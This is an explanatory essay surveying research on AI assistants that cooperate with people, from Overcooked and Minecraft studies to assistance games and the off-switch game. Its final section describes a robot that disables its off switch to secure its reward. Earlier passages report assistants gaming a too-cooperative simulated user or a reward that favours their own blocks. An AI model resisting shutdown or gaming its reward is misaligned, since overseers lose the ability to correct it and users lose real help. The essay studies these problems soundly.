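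People can learn an agent's conventions, and some participants learned during a game to keep out of the agent's way, though it didn't adapt to them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is why agents trained by self-play did less badly with real people than with the imitation of a human player, which couldn't adapt.

### When replanning is enough

Replacing the self-play agents' fixed habits with replanning after every step did not solve the problem. In two kitchens, Carroll and colleagues tested a planner that worked out a nearly optimal plan for both cooks, carried out one step and then planned again. Paired with a copy of itself, it scored even higher than the self-play agents had with their copies, but with the imitation person its score collapsed. Much of the drop seems to have occurred because the planner assumed its partner would move as efficiently as a perfect cook.

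A planner with an exact model of its partner did far better. But when the planner used the first imitation person as its model and played with the second, the two cooks often got stuck repeating the same moves. A slightly wrong human model can therefore be worse than no model at all, at least for a planner that relies on it completely.

These results seem to conflict with the route puzzles that Dragan described, in which replanning made up for much of the effect of the same false assumption about people. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016), the original report on those puzzles, helps explain the difference.

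Liu and colleagues analysed data from 196 of the 234 participants, excluding those who failed attention checks or were affected by a technical error. Each person solved 45 puzzles with five or six targets. Either player could handle some targets alone, while others needed both players at once. The robot that kept to its plan often wasted effort by going for the same target as the person, which happened for 18% of the single-player targets. The robot that replanned after each target saved an average of 0.52 seconds per puzzle.

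Predicting the person's next target from her movements saved another 0.47 seconds, even though the prediction was wrong 27% of the time. A robot that was told her target as soon as she chose it saved 0.69 seconds over the one that replanned, so imperfect predictions gave about two-thirds of the benefit of knowing her target. People also preferred the predictive robots and rated them more trustworthy and perceptive.

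But participants in this experiment only clicked on a target, and the program then moved their avatar there at the same speed as the robot. So the robot could be wrong about which target a person would choose, but not about how long she would take to reach it or whether she would stop halfway. In the cooking game, people hesitate, turn round and stand in doorways. A planner that assumes perfect movement is wrong about them at nearly every step, and it repeats the mistake each time it replans. This is probably why replanning worked so much better on the puzzles.

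### Many artificial partners and no human data

If self-play fails because the agent only ever meets one partner, an alternative to studying people is to give it more partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) did this in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, using a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that the agents would settle on different conventions. They saved an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each agent. A new agent then practised with all 96 versions. These partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

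In the ring example, half of these partners might go clockwise and half anticlockwise. Waiting to see which way the partner goes now earns 95 on average instead of 60, so training rewards this habit, which self-play had removed.

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams that included the new agent delivered significantly more soups than any others, including those with an agent trained, as in Carroll's experiment, on a model of human play. People also preferred the new agent, though only narrowly over the one trained on human play ($p = 0.047$). One participant wrote that some partners knew to move around them, while others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

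This is a serious objection to the claim that a helper must model people. The comparison was a bit unfair to the human-trained agent, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen, fewer than Carroll's group had used. But even if better recordings had closed the gap, an agent trained without human data would have been about as good a partner as an agent that had practised with an imitation of a person.

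The researchers did make assumptions about people, however, when they chose the practice partners. They included untrained and half-trained agents because they expected people to differ in skill. With a test partner that imitated human play, the new agent's team delivered 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 if its practice partners had all been fully trained. With a partner that acted at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Untrained networks are a very crude model of people, but practicing with them seems to have prepared the agent for people who stand still and make mistakes. Strouse and colleagues also tested agents with an imitation of human play to help choose which ones to use in the human study, so human data influenced that choice.

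Their practice partners also all had the same goal, to make as many soups as possible. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many extra moves, so every self-play agent learns to make onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may still want to make tomato soup, and an agent trained only with onion cooks spoils her plan. More random starting points won't fix this, because all the resulting agents maximise the same score. Someone has to realise that people might care about tomatoes and add partners who do. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known and fixed reward.

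*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a later method that deliberately trains partners with different conventions instead of relying on chance to vary them. In a user study in Coordination Ring, it was the only method tested whose teams beat the average score of people playing with an expert human ($p = 0.045$).

Another possibility is to vary the kitchens. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues speculated that self-play might work better if a single agent had to cope with many kitchens, because it would then need more general ways of coordinating. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jha and colleagues confirmed this in 2025 by showing that an agent trained only with itself, but in a huge variety of kitchens, cooperated well with people. This result is harder to reconcile with Dragan's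 view than the one from Strouse and colleagues, because here nobody had chosen partners to represent different kinds of people.

But Zhang and colleagues found that varying the kitchens doesn't remove private conventions. They used a simple foraging task in which two agents must meet at the same goal. When both the partner and the goal locations were new, an agent trained by self-play in many settings earned about half as much as the agent trained with their method. Their method varies both the kitchen and the partner. It also trains the agent to predict what the kitchen will look like at the next step, which it can't do well without predicting its partner's move.

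In their study, 73 people played in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit with six kinds of agent. Teams with the new agent scored significantly higher than all the others, even though it had never trained in either kitchen and most of the other agents had trained specifically for the one they were playing in. People rated the new agent as more adaptable and less frustrating.

Using a simple classifier on the agent's internal state, the researchers could identify whether an artificial partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training. The classifier grew more accurate as the game went on. The agent also used this information. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, since the partner would probably add the next one. With a poor partner, it walked to a pot that already held two onions, to make sure at least one soup got started.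 The agent predicted real people's movements better than chance. The people it classed as most skilled reported the most experience with the game, though the relationship was loose.

So this agent learned a model of its partner without human data. I take this to support a weaker version of Dragan's thesis: an agent that cooperates well with strangers has to work out what kind of partner it has, but it can learn to do this without studying people. Designers can replace recordings of human play with computing, though it takes a lot. Zhang and colleagues used 3 billion practice steps per agent, while Carroll's group had recorded about 18,000 steps of human play per kitchen. This works in Overcooked because the rules limit what a partner could do or want. In a real kitchen, it's much less clear how anyone would generate an artificial partner who, for example, keeps the good knives away from guests.

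Language models offer another source of knowledge about people, because they have learned from a huge amount of human writing. The older models in the PARTNR experiments still weren't good partners, partly because they were slow. Current ones may do much better, but speed would be a problem in Overcooked too, since a step in Carroll's game lasted 0.15 seconds. A language model has surely learned that cooks can walk round a counter in either direction, but it would still have to detect in time which way its partner was going.

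### Keeping the person's options open

All of these agents were given the goal of making soup. A helper that isn't given the goal can try to infer it, as the robot in the corridor did. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes skipping the inference and giving the person more control over what happens, whatever her goal is.

They measure this control by *empowerment*, which is how much a person's actions can affect what happens later. For a person in state $s$ who is about to take a sequence of $T$ actions, written $\vec A_T$, and end up in state $S_T$, it is

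$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(\vec A_T \mid s)} I(\vec A_T; S_T \mid s), \qquad I(\vec A_T; S_T \mid s) = H(S_T \mid s) - H(S_T \mid \vec A_T, s)$$

$H$ is entropy, the measure of uncertainty that the probing car used, so the *mutual information* $I$ is how much knowing her actions reduces the uncertainty about where she ends up. The maximum is over all the ways she might randomize among her possible action sequences. If each action sequence has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach.

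Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and doors C and D lead to the same place. With every door shut, she can only stay where she is, so her empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. Opening B gives her two possible outcomes, or 1 bit, and opening C as well gives her three, or 1.58 bits. Opening A or D after that adds nothing. The robot opens B and C without having to guess where she is going. A robot that tried to infer her goal might wrongly settle on B and leave C shut.

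The researchers compared the two approaches in a simulated grid where heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person and a robot could move them. These are the results of 100 trials for each method with the person in the centre:

| What the robot used | Person reached the goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Inference from two candidate goals, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Inference from two candidate goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
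| Inference with every square as a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment, with no candidate goals | 100% | 4.8 |

When inference failed, the robot had usually put a block on top of the true goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, so the robot got no more evidence and never corrected its mistake. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment took longer to help but didn't get stuck this way. Du and colleagues conclude that inference is better when the list of possible goals is short and correct, and suggest combining the two methods.

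They also tested empowerment on 20 people who played Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing site. A software copilot could override the player's controls. Computing empowerment exactly would have taken too long, so the researchers rewarded the copilot for reaching states from which ten random sequences of actions led to widely different positions. People landed successfully in 33% of games with this copilot and in 17% with an otherwise identical copilot trained without this reward. The rewarded copilot had learned to keep the craft slow and stable, which made it easier to steer.

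Both copilots also received a reward for landing at the right site, although they couldn't see where it was. So the experiment shows that empowerment helps when added to a known type of goal, but not that it can replace one. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot hovered and kept the player from landing, because a craft in the air has more places to go than one on the ground.

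*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the approach to Overcooked. The researchers replace the most control a person could have with the control she actually exercises, which they call *effective empowerment*:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a_t^H; s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $a_t^H$ is the person's action at step $t$, $s^+$ is the state a random number of steps later, and $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the person and the robot. The robot learns two predictions of the future, one that uses the person's current action and one that ignores it. It gets a higher reward when the first prediction fits what happens much better than the second, because her action must then have made a difference.

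They tested this with a program imitating a person as the cook. In Cramped Room, the pair scored 91 points, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 39 when it tried to infer the cook's reward. In Asymmetric Advantages, the corresponding scores were 72, 59 and 60. The assistant sometimes followed the cook's lead, waiting for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then adding another, even though a different pot was nearly full. The results are encouraging, but the researchers didn't test the method with real people, and an assistant that adds only 13 points over random action in Asymmetric Advantages isn't yet very helpful.

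The method doesn't model what the person wants, but it still has to learn how she usually behaves, because its predictions depend on it. If she picks door B half the time and door C the other half, her choice carries 1 bit of information about where she will be. If she always picks B because she wants to go there, her choice carries no information, and by this measure she has no power in that state. The robot could therefore raise its reward by making her less decisive.

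A model of her goals also returns in the argument for why empowerment should help. The researchers prove that, over a long enough horizon,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

where $J$ is the average reward the person achieves, $\beta$ is how reliably she chooses good options, and $e$ is the usual constant 2.718. High empowerment therefore guarantees her at least a certain average reward. But the proof assumes that she is noisily rational and that her goals are spread evenly over everything she could possibly want. Real goals are not spread like that. Many people want soup, and hardly anyone wants an onion in one particular corner of the floor, but a robot that keeps all options open treats both as equally worth protecting.

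The robot's designer also has to decide whose options count. Suppose a box blocks the user's only door, and the only free place to put it is in front of a neighbour's. Moving it raises the user's empowerment from 0 to 1 bit and lowers the neighbour's from 1 bit to 0. A robot that counts only the user will move it. Adding the two people's empowerment together wouldn't settle whether to move it, because the total is 1 bit either way. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that a learned assistant can take away a bystander's options in this way. Without the assistant, the bystander's actions led to a variety of futures, but with it the bystander ended up in the same one whatever they did.

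Even when an assistant is helping only one person, she does not always want more options. The researchers behind effective empowerment point out that a family with a child has fewer choices of where to go on holiday, and that nobody would want an assistant to stop people having children for that reason. The assistant needs to know something about her goal to tell whether she would welcome a loss of options.

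## A building assistant in Minecraft that must work out the goal

A helper can protect someone's options without knowing her goal, but it can't build half of her house without knowing what she wants. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a program to help people build houses in Minecraft, a video game in which players make things out of blocks. Only the player could see the plan of the house, so the program had to work out the design from what the player built. The group, which included Dragan and Russell, trained the program using Russell's assistance game.

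### Two players and one reward

An assistance game has the form

$$\langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

The states $S$, transitions $T$ and discount factor $\gamma$ work as they did for the robot in the corridor. The human now chooses actions from $A^H$ and the robot chooses from $A^R$. Both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $\theta$ is one of the possible goals in $\Theta$. Only the human sees $\theta$. $P_0$ gives the probability of each starting state and goal. A solution is a pair of policies, $\pi_H$ for the human and $\pi_R$ for the robot, that earns the highest average discounted reward.

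In 2014, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues described a similar problem, which they called a hidden-goal Markov decision process. They treated the person as part of the robot's environment. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues instead treated her as a second player, who can choose her actions with the robot in mind, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They also explained why the robot should not simply copy her reward. If it observes that she wants coffee in the morning, it should bring her coffee, not want coffee itself.

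The main example shows what a robot gains by watching a person. The two of them make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. She goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind.

If the robot has to act without seeing her turn, it does best by making 50 of each, worth 50 points. If it sees her make two paperclips, it can infer that $\theta$ is above 0.5 and probably around 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 67.5 points on average. Waiting for her turn is worthwhile if the delay loses fewer than 17.5 points. A robot that could ask for the exact value of $\theta$ would average 67.8 points, so asking before she acts would be worthwhile if it lost fewer than 17.8. The designer doesn't need to add a separate reward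 for learning about the person, as Sadigh did for the probing car, because a robot that knows more about her goal earns more of the shared reward.

### Why a person would teach

Suppose her $\theta$ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she probably likes staples much better and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 points on her own work and gains 4.1 from the robot's.

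Making one of each is her best choice whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). If she considered only her own turn, she would do this only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to prove that expert behaviour is not always the best way to teach a robot, even one that expects expert behaviour. They warn designers that experienced users will violate the assumption of expert behaviour because doing so teaches the robot more effectively.

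They also compared experts with teachers in the grid world that Dragan used to illustrate coaching. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot learned more from the teacher on every measure. It learned best when it assumed a moderately reliable teacher, because a robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish between the many rewards that produce the same path. However, the teachers were simulated and had an exact model of how the robot learned.

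If a robot doesn't expect a person to teach it, it can make her goal impossible to reach. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. She wants one of two shapes, A or B, and two blocks are already in place. The next block has to go at the side for A, but it can go at the side or on top for B.

A robot that assumes she is thinking only about the blocks expects a side block every time if she wants A and half the time if she wants B. If $b$ is its initial belief in A, a side block raises this to

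$$b' = \frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If the robot's belief in A starts at 25%, it rises only to 40%, so the robot finishes shape B. The robot also finishes B if she puts her block on top. Whenever its initial belief in A is below a third, no move will get her A, however rational the robot assumes she is.

In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method, the robot also predicts what a person who understood this would do. If she wanted B, she would put the block on top, because that leaves no doubt, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean A. This lets it identify the goal from a single move in games where each goal has an action that can distinguish it. But someone who wants B might put her block at the side without thinking about the robot, and the robot would then build A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have raised this worry, and reply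 that the robot at least responds more to what she does. They tested the method only in simulation, so we don't know how often people would make such a move by accident.

### More than $10^{400}$ possible houses

Solving an assistance game takes a lot of computation because the robot has to plan for every belief it might come to hold, and the person's best action depends on that belief. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor with a method that doesn't require the person to be perfectly rational. Even so, according to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier studies had used fewer than 20 possible goals.

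The Minecraft game has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The players, who can't talk to each other, build in a space 11 blocks long, 10 wide and 10 high, where each position can be empty or hold one of nine kinds of block. At each step a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Counting every position and kind of block, there are over 20,000 possible actions.

The reward is the progress they make towards the plan:

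$$R = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$$

Here $d(s,\theta)$ is the smallest number of blocks to place or break to turn the current structure $s$ into the planned house $\theta$, and $s'$ is the structure after both players act. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning built almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely when good rewards follow them. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan. When the assistant had to help a simulated builder without seeing the plan, it contributed 0% of the house. The builder needed 203 actions with this assistant and 200 without it.

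The reward explains why, since an assistant with a 30% chance of placing the right block will lose 0.4 points on average if it places one and none if it does nothing. Early in training, nearly every block it could place is likely to lose points, so the assistant most clearly learns to stop building. An assistant that could predict the house would do better, but PPO has to learn to predict and act at the same time from a single noisy reward that also varies with what the builder does.

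The researchers tried to reduce the noise by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They point out that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by keeping the person from building and placing the blocks itself. With this change and extra encouragement to place correct blocks, the assistant built 7% of the house.

### Predicting the house and the builder's next move

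AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing itself and searching through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it is given the rules, including what counts as a win. In Minecraft, the assistant isn't told what the person will do next or which blocks will earn points, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict both, separately from choosing the assistant's actions.

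The network takes in $h$, everything both players have done so far. It estimates how likely each kind of block is at each position in the finished house, and how likely the person is to take each possible action next. As in AlphaZero, it also suggests promising actions and estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the program can correct the network by comparing the predicted house with the real plan, without waiting for a reward to show whether the guess was good.

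To choose an action, the assistant runs many imaginary continuations of the game. At each step in one of these, it takes the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(h)}}{1+N(h,a)}$$

$Q$ is how well the action has turned out in the continuations so far, and $\pi$ is how strongly the network recommends it. $N(h)$ counts the actions tried from this point and $N(h,a)$ counts how many of them were $a$, so an action that the search has neglected gets a bonus. The constant $c$ sets how much the network's recommendation matters. The program then draws a likely reply by the person from the network's predictions and estimates the reward by averaging over the houses she might be building:

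$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\,\hat p(\theta \mid h)$$

If the network gives a 40% chance that the next block in a wall is stone, placing stone is worth $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$, so the assistant does better to wait or work elsewhere. Once the person has placed two stone blocks beside the gap, the chance might rise to 80%, making the same action worth $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. According to *MindZero* (2026), an assistant that waits too long has little left to do, but one that commits too early may have to undo its work.

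Averaging over possible goals can also keep a helper from ruling out a likely goal. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compared averaging with picking one goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and pursuing it. In one case, the most efficient plan for the most likely goal would have made another likely goal unreachable, but the helper that averaged kept both within reach.

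AssistanceZero worked with the same simulated builder that PPO had failed to help. It built 27% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so the improvement didn't come from spending more time on each move. A version without memory gave no useful help, presumably because the order in which someone builds is a good clue to what she will build next.

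Some of the assistant's behaviour looks like ordinary cooperation. It watched a player outline the foundation, then dug the foundation out. When it built the walls too high, the player broke one block, and the assistant removed the rest of the extra layer.

### Eight models of a builder

An assistant needs an enormous number of practice games, so it has to train with a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded only 18 games, played by five people. In half of them, an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. The researchers used these recordings to compare eight models of human players.

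Two of the models were trained only to build the house efficiently. Three copied the recorded players by behaviour cloning, the method used for the imitation cooks in the Overcooked study. One was trained on the games with a helper, one on the games without, and one on both. The last three each added search to one of these imitation models, using it in place of $\pi$ in the formula above. A high $c$ keeps the model close to what people did, and a low $c$ makes it more efficient.

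The table shows both pure reward maximisers and the versions of the other two types that used all the recordings. Prediction error is the average loss when predicting what real players did by themselves, measured the same way as for the tissue classifier.

| Simulated builder | Prediction error | House finished after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
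| Reward only, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real players | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

An error of 1.89 means that the model typically gave the player's actual move a probability of about 15%, which is good given how many moves were possible. An error of 12.23 means a probability of about one in 200,000. The PPO builder approximates the noisily rational person in Dragan's models of walkers and drivers. That model was useful when the person had only a few options, but here it predicted people very poorly. Real builders pause, wander and place blocks in an order that an efficient program would never choose.

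The imitators predicted individual moves best but built too slowly. A small mistake put them in a situation that wasn't in the recordings, where they were more likely to make another. Adding the search fixed most of this but slightly reduced accuracy.

The researchers then trained an assistant with each builder and tested every assistant with all eight builders. The builders that combined imitation with planning generally produced the best assistants, and the pure reward maximisers produced the worst. These results support Dragan's thesis well, but not her usual model of humans. Encouragingly, 18 recorded games were enough to make a usable builder, although five players are too few to represent everyone who might want help building a house.

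The final comparison used the combined builder trained on all the recordings. This builder needed 245 actions when working alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built 26% of the house. With an assistant that imitated the expert helper, it still needed 241 actions, and the assistant built 3% of the house.

### Sixteen people and three helpers

Sixteen people then tried the assistants. Each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-trained assistant and with a human expert, in varying orders. They did not know which helper they had. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant's 1.7 and the expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections.

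This is a success for assistance games, which had previously been limited almost entirely to toy problems. But the comparison with imitation is weaker than it looks from the ratings, because the two assistants had unequal chances to learn how to help. The imitation-trained assistant first learned from 10,000 simulated games, but had only nine recorded games of an expert helping, while AssistanceZero could practise helping as often as the researchers' computers allowed.

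The study doesn't compare assistance games with the obvious alternative, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers usually train chatbots this way: people compare answers, and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues did not attempt a full version because people normally judge one response at a time, and more than half of the assistant's actions are movements. It is hard to judge whether stepping left was more helpful than stepping up. The study therefore shows that assistance games work on a problem that doesn't suit the usual method, but not whether they work better than that method.

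Minecraft also makes progress toward the goal unusually easy to score. Every block is right or wrong, and the participants were following a plan the researchers had given them. A participant designing her own house might not have known whether she wanted a balcony until she saw the walls.

### How much a shared goal leaves unsolved

Even with an exact reward, two players may struggle to find the best way to work together. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game with many rounds. In each round, the person sees her current goal and acts, and the assistant sees only her action before choosing its own. She has to choose an action that is useful in itself and also shows the assistant what she wants, but they haven't agreed on what each action means.

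With ten possible goals and ten actions each, she has $10^{10}$ possible policies and so does the assistant, which gives $10^{20}$ pairs. The researchers measure how far the players fall short of a share $\alpha$ of what the best pair would have earned over $T$ rounds:

$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)})$$

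They give fast learning algorithms whose average shortfall per round shrinks to zero when $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, about 63%. They also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every such game unless RP = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised programs could solve every problem whose answers are quick to check.

The limit applies to the hardest games, so an assistant could still do much better with houses, which have straight walls and roofs on top. The 63% guarantee requires the person to follow a learning algorithm too. The goal may change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does.

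When an assistant helps several people, they may not share a goal. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) consider a robot that watches several people demonstrate what they want and then tries to do what is best for the group. This gives each person a reason to mislead the robot.

In a hypothetical case, five people each build a sample wall, and the robot then builds a wall in the most popular material, breaking ties in favour of wood. Two people want wood, two want brick, and the fifth values glass at 1, brick at 0.6 and wood at 0. If she builds in glass, the tie goes to wood, so she gets 1 from her own wall and nothing from the robot's. If she builds in brick, she gets 0.6 from each wall, or 1.2 in total, so she pretends to want brick.

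Fickinger and colleagues adapt a theorem about voting that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. When people care little about the demonstrations themselves, a rule that doesn't use chance can give everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do only if one person decides or there are two possible outcomes. But demonstrations can leave people worse off for lying. If everyone has to build two sample walls before the robot builds one, the fifth person gets 2 by being honest and 1.8 by pretending, so she builds in glass. This helps only when the demonstration is worth something to her, which isn't the case with a chatbot, where she would lose nothing by typing a false preference.

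People who aren't players can lose out too, like the neighbour whose door the robot blocked. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tested 400 randomly generated layouts and found that helping one person reduced a bystander's control in 27% to 96% of cases, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective.

### Are a person's values a reward?

All these versions assume that $\theta$ exists and that the person knows it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that no such number exists for much of what people care about. Carroll also led the Overcooked study, so this criticism comes partly from within the field.

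They argue that people's preferences can have gaps. They describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better, but that doesn't mean she values them equally. If she did, a slightly higher salary in the second country would make her prefer it, and for many people it wouldn't. A reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the same point about the assistance game, where giving the person a single utility assumes that her preferences are complete.

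Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values such as honesty, beauty or health, often at the moment of choosing. If an assistant knows only that the player chose the wooden door, it can't tell what she would want for the windows. It would need to know whether she chose wood because it was easy to get or because her grandmother's house had a wooden door. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people also construct their preferences while interacting with AI systems.

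Another problem is that the usual reward depends only on the present state, so it can't represent a wish to keep a promise unless the designer thought to include the promise in the state.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value off against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Building a house from a plan is one of these tasks, so their criticism doesn't undermine the Minecraft result, only the step from that result to an assistant for someone's whole life. They propose that such an assistant should aim to meet standards for a good assistant that the people affected have agreed on, rather than to satisfy one person's preferences or a sum of everyone's.

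I find the criticism convincing but the alternative much less developed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person being helped, so a good assistant would still have to do most of what AssistanceZero does. But when the person has no settled preference, an assistant that maximises an average reward picks something for her, while one that can represent her lack of a settled preference could show her that she faces a hard choice. Nobody has yet shown how to train a general assistant to do this reliably.

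### Assistance games in conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying their method to language models. Chat messages would be the actions, a description of a task would be $\theta$, and another language model would play the person. A third model would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the real task. An assistant that failed but convinced the simulated person it had succeeded would then score badly.

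Since then, other researchers have built parts of this. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed $\theta$ with a list of plain-language goals that can grow and shrink. A shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients" and later add that the cake is for twelve people and must contain no dairy. The program uses a language model to propose sets of goals, compares them in pairs to see which fits the conversation better, and acts on those that win often enough. In shopping, household and coding tasks, it matched users' intentions better than assistants without such a list. The researchers don't claim that its answers are optimal.

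Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use an assistance game to decide when to ask. Zhi-Xuan is a co-author, which fits the earlier concession about narrow tasks. Their assistant, REVOIR, estimates the value of asking a question and then acting, and compares it with the value of acting immediately:

$$\text{ask if } V^{\text{ask}}(s,b) > V^{\text{act}}(s,b)$$

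Both values depend on the state $s$ and the assistant's belief $b$ about what the user wants, and both include a penalty for using the user's time.

Suppose someone asks an assistant who won the last World Cup, and there is a 60% chance that she means the men's. A correct answer is worth 1, and each question or correction subtracts 0.1. If the assistant gets only one try, answering about the men's is worth 0.6 on average and asking which one she means is worth 0.9, so it should ask. If she can correct a wrong answer, answering is worth $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.96$, so it should answer without asking.

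In tests with ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked for less clarification overall when users could correct it. In a simulated kitchen where users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56% to 59% of those preferences. An assistant trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models did not work out for themselves when to ask. With more reasoning effort, they generally asked for less clarification, apparently because they spent the effort improving an answer to what might be the wrong question.

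All the users in these tests were language models, and an assistant can learn to exploit a simulated user, much as a vacuum can exploit a badly written reward. In preliminary experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the simulated user was so cooperative that it revealed the next part of its hidden goal in response to any vague question. The assistant soon learned to keep asking whether the user had anything to add. It learned to ask specific questions only after the researchers trained it with a stricter simulated user.

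## A robot with an off switch and the value of being unsure

An assistant that is unsure what its user wants has a reason to ask her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that the same uncertainty can give a robot a reason to let her switch it off.

Suppose a household robot is about to throw away a stack of papers on the kitchen table. It can disable its off switch and throw the papers away, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. This is an assistance game with a single round. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but only she knows whether the papers matter.

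### Why a robot that is sure of its goal resists

Russell argues, contrary to what some people have said, that a machine may resist being switched off even if no one programs it to preserve itself, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose the written reward gives 10 points for a clear table, and the robot treats that reward as certain. Throwing the papers away is then worth 10. Waiting is worth 10 if she lets the robot go ahead and 0 if she doesn't, so waiting is never better, and it is worse if there is any chance that she will press the switch. To this robot, her pressing the switch is an accident that stops it from finishing the job, like a lightning strike.

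Now suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that throwing the papers away is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$ on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If she never makes a mistake, waiting is worth 6, because she lets the good action through and stops the bad one.

If she makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth

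$$0.6 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10\,e = 6 - 10e$$

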